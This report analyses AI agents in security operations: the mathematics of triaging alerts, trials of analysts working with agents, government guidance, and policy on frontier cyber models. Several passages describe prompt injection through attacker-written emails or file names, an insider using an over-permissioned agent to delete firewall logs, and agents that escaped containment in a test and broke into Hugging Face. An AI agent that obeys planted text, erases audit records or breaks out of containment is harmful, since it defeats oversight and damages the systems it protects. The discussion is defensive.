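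The same agent looks much more useful if it only flags alerts for analysts to review. At five minutes per alert, analysts would need 833 hours a day to read everything, but about nine hours to read the 109 alerts that the agent flags. However, every other day the agent closes an alert about a real attack without anyone seeing it.

Whether to isolate a machine before a person has looked depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that a flagged machine is really under attack, L the damage that acting now would prevent compared with waiting for a person, and C the cost of isolating a healthy machine. Acting alone is better if

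p × L > (1 − p) × C

With p at 8.7%, L has to be more than about 10.5 times C for the agent to act alone. If isolating a healthy laptop costs £50 of somebody's working time, the agent should act alone whenever waiting would cost more than about £525 in a real attack. If isolating the records server costs £20,000, the threshold is about £210,000. The hospital could sensibly let the agent isolate laptops but require it to ask before isolating the server, even when the evidence is equally strong. The agent would still interrupt a hundred staff a day, and they might well get it switched off.

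Reversible actions lower C. Blocking one connection for ten minutes is less disruptive than disconnecting a machine until morning, and a person can undo the block with a click. Delay raises L. Some intruders using the ARTEX framework gained privileged access in under three hours, so a five-minute wait for approval usually does little harm. But if the analysts go home at six, an alert at midnight may wait eight or nine hours. The hospital could have the agent ask for approval during the day and act without it at night.

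Better evidence raises p. Suppose the agent isolates a machine only if the machine also fails a second, independent check, which 90% of attacked machines and 10% of healthy ones fail. The agent then isolates eight or nine attacked machines and ten healthy ones, so it is right almost half the time. It also leaves about one more attacked machine connected each day, which an analyst would have to catch. This assumes that the second check is independent, which it isn't if the agent just reconsiders the same evidence.

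### How many attacks agents miss

Tsegai and colleagues tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity. Of these, 225 belonged to an attack. Each agent got one alert at a time and had to search the logs before closing or escalating it. Five common agent designs, all using the same model, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

When their searches found no records, the agents often concluded that an alert was harmless, even though they may have searched in the wrong place. In these cases, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents also became less accurate when they reviewed their own decisions. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

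The researchers then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent gives a verdict, a second argues against it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and its published scores imply that it wrongly escalated about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless ones, or roughly 1%. These rates are close to those of the hypothetical agent above. About 95% of AIDA's escalations were correct, but only because attacks made up 18% of the test alerts. If ten in 10,000 alerts were attacks, the same error rates would make fewer than one escalation in ten correct.

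The 3.1% is also less impressive than it looks, because two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and on another network the same rules might often flag harmless activity. But a test with so little variety can't show how well AIDA would handle other attacks. The comparison between designs is more informative, since they all had the same easy alerts and most still missed half of them.

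An agent can miss half of the alerts without missing half of the attacks. All 225 alerts came from one campaign, and even the worst design escalated about 67 of them. An analyst who received 67 warnings in four days would probably have investigated. An intruder quiet enough to set off only one alert would benefit most from a careless agent.

A SOC may find it hard to measure what its own agent misses. Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, argues that models improve fastest where a program can check whether they succeeded, and that defence has no easy check of this kind because a company that has seen no intruder may have missed one. Montenegro expects more capable models to widen the gap between attack and defence about as often as they narrow it. That may be too pessimistic about sorting alerts, because researchers can score agents on recordings of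 known attacks, as Tsegai and colleagues did, and a SOC can add simulated attacks to its own alert queue.

### Trials of analysts with and without AI

The most detailed trial comes from Microsoft, which sells the agent it tested. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. One group of 52 worked without AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious listed first. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had chosen it.

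Bono calculates that analysts with the agent would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent closed every email it judged harmless and people read only the rest. Skipping the closed emails accounts for 83% of the gain. Analysts with the agent spent about 50 seconds on each email, compared with 57 seconds for the group without AI, and that difference could be due to chance.

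The 6.5 figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as it made none on the 93 emails Bono drew from. In Microsoft's larger internal tests, the agent was closer to 80% accurate. At that accuracy, the gain falls to about five times, and to three times if malicious emails are also more common. Analysts working with the agent would then catch 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% without it. After adjusting for experience, the gap shrinks to four percentage points and could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out harm from closing emails automatically.

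Bono gave analysts some false verdicts to see whether they would catch the agent's errors. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts judging the same kind of email without AI. The agent misled analysts much less when it called a harmless email malicious. They wrongly judged 54% of these emails malicious, compared with 48% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

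Bono concludes that having people check the emails an agent has cleared brings little benefit, because people tend to agree with the agent. But analysts in the trial caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had called harmless, which is some reason to check anyway. If an agent misses 20 of every 100 malicious emails, checking would catch about 11 of those 20 at that rate. Reading hundreds of harmless emails to find those 11 could be worthwhile at a bank but a waste of time at a company where one stolen password gives access to very little.

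Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this habit of trusting a machine's output too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions on a labelling task. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. SOC analysts also have many reasons to avoid extra effort, especially at the end of a long shift.

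The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran the other large trial with Dropzone AI, which makes the agent being tested. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports that the organisers randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated cases with either the agent or ordinary tools.

| | With the agent | Without |
|---|---|---|
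| First case: accuracy | 97% | 86% |
| Second case: accuracy | 85% | 81% |
| First case: time | 45% less | – |
| Second case: time | 61% less | – |

The time savings are large enough to be believable even when a sponsor reports them. The accuracy gain is less clear. Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025) reports that analysts with AI were 22% to 29% more accurate, but the scores above work out to gains of 13% and 5%. The announcement may refer to a different measure. Participants also had to confirm attacks from alerts that somebody had already escalated, so the trial couldn't show whether the agent would lead analysts to dismiss a real attack.

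### Agents in working SOCs

Early studies of real SOCs were about chatbots. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises one in which 45 analysts at a single organisation sent 3,090 questions to GPT-4 over ten months. Nearly a third of the questions were about what a command meant. The analysts used the model to make sense of data and to write, and made the important decisions themselves.

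*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent instead. Two doctoral students spent 14 months working shifts as analysts at a university's SOC and built an agent that did what they had been doing by hand. It looked up addresses, searched the logs, worked out whose device was involved and drafted a report. It ran on small open-weight models inside the building, so no sensitive data left the university. It had read-only access, so a run that went wrong would waste an investigation but change nothing. The National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research paid for the work, so nobody involved was selling the product, although the researchers were judging something they had built.

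Six other analysts used the agent on 108 tickets between late April and July 2026. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. In 34 reports, they deleted the action it recommended without proposing another, often while keeping nearly all of its evidence.

The agent's main weakness was that it lacked information about the university's normal activity. It marked 40 tickets as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved one kind of connection that students commonly set up for their own projects. Every analyst knew this, but it wasn't in any database the agent could search. At a bank, the same connection might have been a good reason to isolate the machine.

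In seven cases, the agent called something malicious and the analyst called it harmless. Banstola and colleagues judged one of these a clear mistake by the agent and the others matters of opinion. They recorded no case of the agent calling an attack harmless, but their method was unlikely to find one. If the analyst had agreed with the agent, as nearly half of Bono's analysts did, the two verdicts would have matched in the records.

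In the first four weeks, analysts ran only three tickets through the agent, and one analyst insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. Then the researchers made the agent attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Separate software took the screenshots, so the model could not have invented them, and analysts could check claims quickly. In the last four weeks of the study, nearly half of the SOC's tickets went through the agent. The sample of three is far too small to prove that the screenshots caused the increase, but that explanation fits the labelling experiment, in which people corrected more mistakes when correcting them was easy.

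Analysts still needed to check the agent's work. In one report, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared nowhere in its evidence, and an analyst caught this only by asking where the address had come from.

Banstola and colleagues estimate time savings of 30% to 50% for the three heaviest users, but the estimate is uncertain because it relies on what analysts remembered about working by hand.

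| Analyst | Tickets | Median with the agent | Analyst's own estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine tickets, 20–30 for complex ones |

A5 may have saved no time, depending on how many of the 19 tickets were complex. On the other hand, the measured times include breaks and interruptions, so they are too long. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked ones that suited it.

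Practitioners elsewhere seem to make a similar distinction. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for reports and other routine work but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They worried more that staff who relied on a model would miss attacks than about false alarms, the traditional complaint in SOCs. Many still felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the technology.

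None of this shows how common SOC agents are. Thurner and colleagues interviewed only people who had already used language models, and the university is only one site. Montenegro's firm, Futurum, surveyed 933 security decision-makers in the first half of 2026, but the published results cover preparedness, not use. Of those surveyed, 55.9% said their organisation had rules for using AI but no technical means to detect or contain an agent that an attacker had taken over. Futurum advises technology companies, some of which sell products for this problem, so the figure should be read with some caution.

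### Wide permissions and planted instructions

If an AI agent can isolate any machine in a hospital, an attacker who takes control of it could shut the hospital down. The attacker may not even need to steal the agent's password. Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as text (Mostafavi, 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*). An agent that reads an email or a file name may therefore follow instructions that an attacker has written there. This attack is called prompt injection.

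SOC agents are especially exposed to this, because reading what attackers have written is their job. An agent that books meetings might go months without seeing a hostile message, while one that sorts phishing emails sees them every day. Thurner and colleagues had left prompt injection out of the risks they asked about, and the practitioners kept bringing it up anyway. (Defenders can use the same weakness. The agent in the JADEPUFFER ransomware case acted on text that someone had apparently planted for intruders.)

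Read-only access limits the damage an attacker can do through an agent but doesn't prevent it entirely. The university's agent could not have disconnected a server, even with instructions from an attacker. But planted text might still have caused it to label an attack harmless, and Bono's results suggest that a person would then be less likely to notice.

An insider can also misuse an agent that has more access than it needs, just by asking. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), government agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that an investigator might have needed. The employee is outside the privileged IT group, but the agent has permission to delete the logs and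 carries out requests regardless of who makes them.

### What governments advise

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced guidance on using AI agents. CISA and the US National Security Agency wrote it with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all before automating it.

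Taken literally, that would keep agents out of most SOC work, since a company's security logs are among its most sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more permissive in further guidance on 27 May. It gives sorting alerts as an example of good use, and accepts that agents might carry out several prepared responses at once during a crisis. Under the guidance, agents may act alone if the action is narrow, reversible and approved in advance, but a person should approve anything with a large effect, including restoring a system from backup.

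By this standard, the hospital could let its agent isolate laptops on a list that managers had approved beforehand, but not wipe them. However, the standard doesn't require the agent to be accurate, so an agent that isolated 100 healthy laptops a day would still comply.

The joint guidance also says that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It advises that agents stop and ask when unsure, and that organisations give them little autonomy at first, extend it in stages, and take it back if the agent fails. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, but still expected agents to become a "force multiplier" for defenders.

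Approval works only if the person has time to think about each request. In the example, an analyst would get 109 requests a day and find that more than nine in ten were false alarms. After a week, the analyst might refuse a genuine one out of habit, or approve everything to clear the queue. The Australian agency lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks but doesn't say how many approvals one person can handle. An agent that requests approval ten times a day with good evidence is probably safer than one that does so a hundred times, even if it misses slightly more attacks.

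### Who answers for a mistake

If a person disconnects the wrong server, the hospital knows whom to ask, but if an agent does it, the cause might be the model, the software around it, the permissions the hospital granted or the analyst who clicked "approve". Happe and colleagues describe how responsibility for agents that test security is spread among users, model makers and tool builders, and the same applies to agents in a SOC. Under the joint guidance, organisations should settle in advance who owns the risk. At the university, the analyst signed every report and took responsibility for it. That is fair when the analyst has ten minutes and a set of screenshots, but much less so when there are a hundred approvals to get through.

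Finding the cause of a failure requires good logs. The agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved and what it did, and preventing the agent from altering the record. If it asks to delete a log, a person should have to approve the request. They also recommend systems that compare the agent's own reports with independent records. That seems wise, because monitors that relied on a model's reasoning failed to catch one of Anthropic's incidents.

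The agencies admit that this is difficult. An agent's records are long and repetitive, and the same request can lead to different actions on different days, so an investigator may not be able to reproduce a mistake. It is even harder when several agents work together, because each may have responded reasonably to another's output.

### Junior analysts and small organisations

Sorting alerts is dull, but many analysts learn the job by doing it. The university's SOC mostly employs students for one or two years. Its managers wanted users who would notice the agent's mistakes, so they gave it only to people they considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months. If agents do all the sorting, it isn't clear how new analysts would learn to notice those mistakes.

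In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors. Bono's likely explanation is that juniors sort such emails every day, while senior staff have moved on to other work. If so, the skill fades without use, and a SOC that hands the task to an agent may gradually lose the ability to check the agent's work. Having juniors sort a sample of alerts before they see the agent's verdict would keep them in practice and measure how often the agent is wrong. One of the university's analysts also saw a benefit for learning, because spending less time on procedure left more time to study each case in depth.

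A dental practice has no SOC and no junior analysts, so it can only buy protection from a supplier, whose agent may monitor thousands of customers. That could be much better than having no monitoring. But the supplier has even less information about the practice than the university's agent had about its students, so its agent will flag more unusual but harmless activity. A mistake in the supplier's software could also disconnect many customers at once.

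The Australian Signals Directorate publishes questions for buyers to ask suppliers, including what results they have measured in real operations, who is accountable when the AI makes an error, and what happens if the AI stops working. The last question matters because a supplier that depends on one commercial model could find in the middle of an incident, as Hugging Face did, that the model refuses to read the attack logs.

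The agency also recommends testing a tool on one's own systems before relying on it, which a dental practice can't do. But the practice can decide beforehand which machines the supplier's agent may disconnect without asking, since nobody there will be awake to approve anything at night. The receptionist's laptop could be one of them. The computer that holds the appointments and X-rays is a harder choice, because being without it for a morning means sending patients home, but leaving it connected overnight could mean losing the records altogether.

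## What governments, laboratories and critics conclude, and the measures they propose

The owner of a dental practice can't run a cyber range or analyse data on thousands of breaches, so they have to rely on what officials and companies tell them. The judgements of officials and companies are a kind of evidence, because these people often know things they can't publish. How much weight a judgement deserves depends on what the speaker has seen, what they gain from being believed, and how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

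### How earlier forecasts fared

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, drawing on classified intelligence and public sources. Its forecasts are specific enough to check, and each uses a standard phrase to show how likely the NCSC thought the outcome was.

| Forecast for the period to 2027 | Likelihood given | Position in December 2026 |
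|---|---|---|
| AI makes intrusions more frequent and intense | Almost certain | The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| AI improves existing techniques and does not create new kinds of attack | Highly likely | Right so far |
| More groups gain access to AI intrusion tools | Highly likely | Right; ARTEX spread within months |
| AI shortens the time from disclosure to exploitation | Almost certain | More flaws come under attack within a month, but nobody has shown that AI is the reason |
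| A divide opens between systems that keep pace and many that don't | Almost certain | Probably right |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | OpenAI's agents carried one out in July |

Most of the correct forecasts predicted that an existing trend would continue, which is the easiest kind to get right. The clearest miss is in the last row. The NCSC expected skilled people to stay involved in advanced attacks, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown flaws, with nobody directing them. No attacker had planned the break-in, so the forecast arguably didn't cover it. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, so about three in ten events rated "unlikely" should still happen.

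The NCSC has forecast what attackers would do more accurately than what models could do, and its errors have mostly been about how soon agents would work alone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, recall that in late March 2026 the NCSC reported that no public model could complete a simulated attack on a company from start to finish. Claude Mythos Preview did so in AISI's tests the following month.

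In bolder new forecasts, Martin reports, the agency considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. It also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in cyber operations by then.

### Three warnings in six months

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, signed a joint warning to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and write, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They ask leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They admit that none of this advice is new. They also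 want defenders to use AI.

The agencies see secret intelligence and reports from victims, but they gave no figures outsiders could check. They sell nothing, although an agency usually suffers more for failing to warn of a disaster than for warning of one that never comes. Warnings can also help agencies win funding. By November the NCSC had £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive agents.

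The second warning, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (27 August), predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa and Mastercard. The signatories want AI companies to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals, and they want governments to fund and coordinate defence.

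The signatories have relevant evidence, because AI companies can see how people misuse their models and banks know how often they are attacked. Many signatories also sell the models and security products that they want defenders to use. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only five weeks before the letter, and it may have welcomed a shift in attention from that incident to attackers in general.

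Both warnings were roughly right about timing, since the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, but "months" is vague enough that many other dates would also have fit. In early November, officials and experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found.

On 1 December, after GPT-6.2 Astra beat the Zero Energy range, the NCSC told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards. It also expects defenders to be able to detect such attacks, and says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It expects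 open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027.

This is the most useful of the three warnings for the dental practice because it is based on a published test, its authors state the test's limits, and it gives a deadline for acting.

### Two views inside the NCSC

The NCSC's leaders differ in emphasis. In April 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI hacking tools could be a "net positive" for security if people secured them (Tidy, *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*, BBC). Horne has also argued that using AI to find flaws could be good in the long run if technology suppliers do so (Digital Watch, *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*). The agency's annual report in November was optimistic because defenders own the systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The NCSC therefore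 expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage", but only if they invest.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, was more pessimistic in September. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument that attackers can check their agents' success far more easily than defenders can, and that a defending agent's mistakes damage the systems it is meant to protect. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon wrote that a botched defence looks much like an attack to a company's board.

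Horne is describing what defenders could achieve if they spent the money, while Chismon is describing what automated tools can do safely now. Chismon's claim is easier to test, and the evidence mostly supports it. Coding agents produce many patches that pass every check but are still wrong, and agents that sort alerts do best when a person reviews their work. Chismon also works for an agency that is building defensive agents, so has little to gain from calling them unready. Horne's claim is much harder to refute, because if attackers pull ahead, people can always say that defenders didn't invest enough.

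### What the sceptics doubt

Some critics think AI companies have exaggerated the danger. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws Anthropic had reported. His main objection was that Anthropic would not release the details and expected people to trust it.

This was a fair complaint in June. Anthropic has since published more figures, which VulnCheck used to criticise the company, but outsiders still can't judge the many findings Anthropic has kept private. Schneier also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models, but that claim is hard to establish without the missing data. Independent tests by AISI and CAISI showed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting flaws, but did not settle whether it was better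 than other models at finding them.

The security start-up AISLE says that widely available models, run in a good harness, can match or beat Mythos's findings in some open-source programs, according to Aspen Digital. If so, withholding Mythos would gain defenders very little. The objection is that AISLE's models were shown where to look.

This matters because most of the code examined in a search is sound, and the model has to recognise it as such. Suppose Packhorse has 2,000 functions (small blocks of code) and one contains a serious flaw. A small model that always recognises the flaw when shown that function would get a perfect score. But if it also wrongly flags 5% of sound functions, a search of the whole program would produce one real finding and about 100 false ones, and the two volunteers would have to check them all. A harness can filter out some false alarms, so AISLE may still be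 right, but testing its claim requires searching a whole program and counting the false alarms. AISLE gains if customers believe that the harness matters more than the model, and Anthropic gains if they believe the opposite.

Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI companies have a financial motive for making frightening announcements, which may help them look important when they need enormous investment. They also argue that attackers have so far relied on familiar weaknesses, which agrees with the NCSC's findings, and that AI does not yet get attackers into organisations with sound basic security. This last claim is harder to maintain after the Hugging Face intrusion. They attribute the intrusion mainly to poor containment by OpenAI, which explains why the agents got out but not how they then got into Hugging Face.

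Commercial motives are a weaker explanation for the results on Zero Energy, because a government institute ran that test.

### Giving defenders the models first

Early access helps defenders find flaws faster. It can also speed up repair if the organisation that finds a flaw can fix it. Microsoft can find and fix flaws in its own products. A hospital with the same model might find the flaw in Packhorse, but it would still have to wait for the two volunteers and its records supplier.

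The hospital could use the model to check things it controls, such as passwords, permissions and machines it has connected to the internet by mistake. Some evidence suggests that this works. Martin reports that the British government planned a four-week trial of frontier AI on its own networks, Project DROMOS, and then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical. AISI used frontier models to confirm set-up mistakes in its own cloud systems at fairly low cost.

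Both organisations employ people who can tell a real problem from a false one. Aspen Digital points out that many defenders can't, and that giving them models without help to check the results "delivers noise without signal". It wants CISA to offer training and worked examples as well as a catalogue of tools. The August letter's request would therefore probably help hospitals most if the firms that supply and run their systems also got access from AI companies.

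### Delaying or restricting release

Restricted access is meant to give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, but it does not fix them. An American executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme in which companies share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before release. The Packhorse patch took 45 days, so a 30-day delay could easily end before a patch was ready.

Open-weight models limit how long defenders' head start can last. In July, AISI estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier. That is enough time for a well-staffed company to find and fix many flaws and install the patches. Open-source projects have been much slower, and most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by late May still had no known patch in November. Members of Project Glasswing published far more flaws than before, but the number that attackers exploited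 did not clearly fall.

Restrictions can also take models away from defenders. The US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic needed a licence to supply the models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. It couldn't quickly separate foreign users from its other customers, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

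Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a frontier developer should negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources and keep open-weight models in reserve. Most cannot realistically build their own frontier models, because two countries control about 90% of the necessary computing power. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from its users, which is usually a worry because criminals keep access, but it also protects hospitals from losing theirs. Hugging Face's responders used an open-weight model when commercial models refused to help. In July the US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, which would restrict American hospitals without stopping foreign criminals from using them.

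Denying a country access to the best models also harms people outside it. If a Chinese router maker can't use them, its customers abroad are left with routers containing flaws that the models would have found. Under China's reporting law, however, the state would learn of each flaw the models found before most users had a fix.

Delaying a model's general release by a few months seems worthwhile if defenders get access in the meantime and have the staff to use it. The case for a longer delay weakens once an open-weight model can do the same things.

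### Deadlines and money

Anthropic's shorter publication deadlines put pressure on the people who write fixes, while CISA's three-day rule applies to the federal agencies that install them. The NCSC now goes further and wants organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet "within hours (rather than days)".

Few organisations could patch everything they run that quickly. The NCSC also advises them to disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet and put much of the rest behind a login system, which makes fast patching more realistic. A hospital can't patch 200 exposed systems in an afternoon, but it might manage ten. Disconnecting systems also protects them from flaws that nobody has found yet, which a shorter deadline can't do.

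Funding maintainers would speed up repair, the stage where open-source software is furthest behind. To keep up with Anthropic's reports and clear the existing queue within a year, maintainers would have to patch about 1,020 flaws a month, ten times as many as they do now. Even if only a third of the reports deserved a fix, they would have to more than triple their current rate.

Paying existing maintainers to work full time might provide much of the labour needed to judge reports of flaws. Training new people to do it would take longer. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to coordinate these reports better. Aspen Digital complains that nobody has explained how Gold Eagle would check and rank patches, work that people still mostly do. Better coordination could at least stop five companies from reporting the same flaw to volunteer maintainers.

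### Software with fewer flaws

Fewer flaws in new software would mean less work at every later stage. Horne blames the present backlog on decades of "doing tech on the cheap", and the British government plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches caused by insecure products. A supplier that ships a flawed records system may lose little when criminals use the flaw, because the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Liability would change that, but only gradually, and it would not fix a scanner that the hospital bought ten years ago.

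The European Union has already passed a law, the Cyber Resilience Act, that requires manufacturers to assess risks, handle security flaws and supply updates for a set period. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are using, with a first notice due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start in December 2027.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents undermine four assumptions behind the act: that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a maker can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, that exploitation is rare enough to stand out, and that fixes keep pace with discoveries. He argues that the law can still work if the first assumption fails and flaws are found in large numbers, because makers can show that they dealt sensibly with the worst ones. But it can't work if the other three fail, since a product could then pass its assessment one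 week and become easy to attack the next, even if nobody changed it.

The point about timing is the strongest. The act requires makers to assess a product before sale and again only after a substantial change, although an agent can find new flaws at any time. But products could become unsafe after sale long before AI, which is why the act also requires updates. The claim about rare exploitation looks premature, because attackers still use only a tiny fraction of published flaws, so an attack remains a useful signal. Large firms seem to keep pace with fixes, at least for the flaws that outsiders can see, but many open-source projects don't.

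Mayoral-Vilches wants agents to test and defend products continuously, and works for a company that develops such agents. Regular retesting after sale would address the main weakness without requiring every manufacturer to buy a defensive agent.

### Keeping a method secret while users move

An embargo on a software flaw usually lasts weeks, but Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to keep a secret while much of the internet replaces its encryption.

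On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government. The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand future quantum computers. They are withholding their methods, restricting access to the findings, and adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

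Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most software flaws. Packhorse's users need one update, but no single patch can replace a type of encryption that many products use. If the companies published the method now, attackers could start work at once and most users would have no quick defence.

The secret may not last, though. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they note that "American labs are not the only research labs." Other researchers also now know from the announcement that there is something to find. Agents have already found a software flaw from a similarly rough hint, although mathematics may be harder to search.

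Partial disclosure has also led to rumours. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said whether the findings weaken or completely break them. Some people feared that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common methods. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collects that advice along with a report that British officials had confirmed the discovery and saw "no immediate threat".

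Schneier's complaint about unverifiable claims applies here too, but the British confirmation makes it less serious. Anthropic and OpenAI are also competitors with little reason to vouch for each other. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the weaknesses exist, but they have much less evidence about how long an attacker would need to exploit them. A hospital needs to know that before it decides how much to spend on moving early.

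Switching to new encryption early would protect only what the hospital sends afterwards. The NSA warned in its 2 December advisory that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. If somebody copied a patient's records last year and the weaknesses are serious enough to expose them, the records will stay private only until somebody else finds the method.
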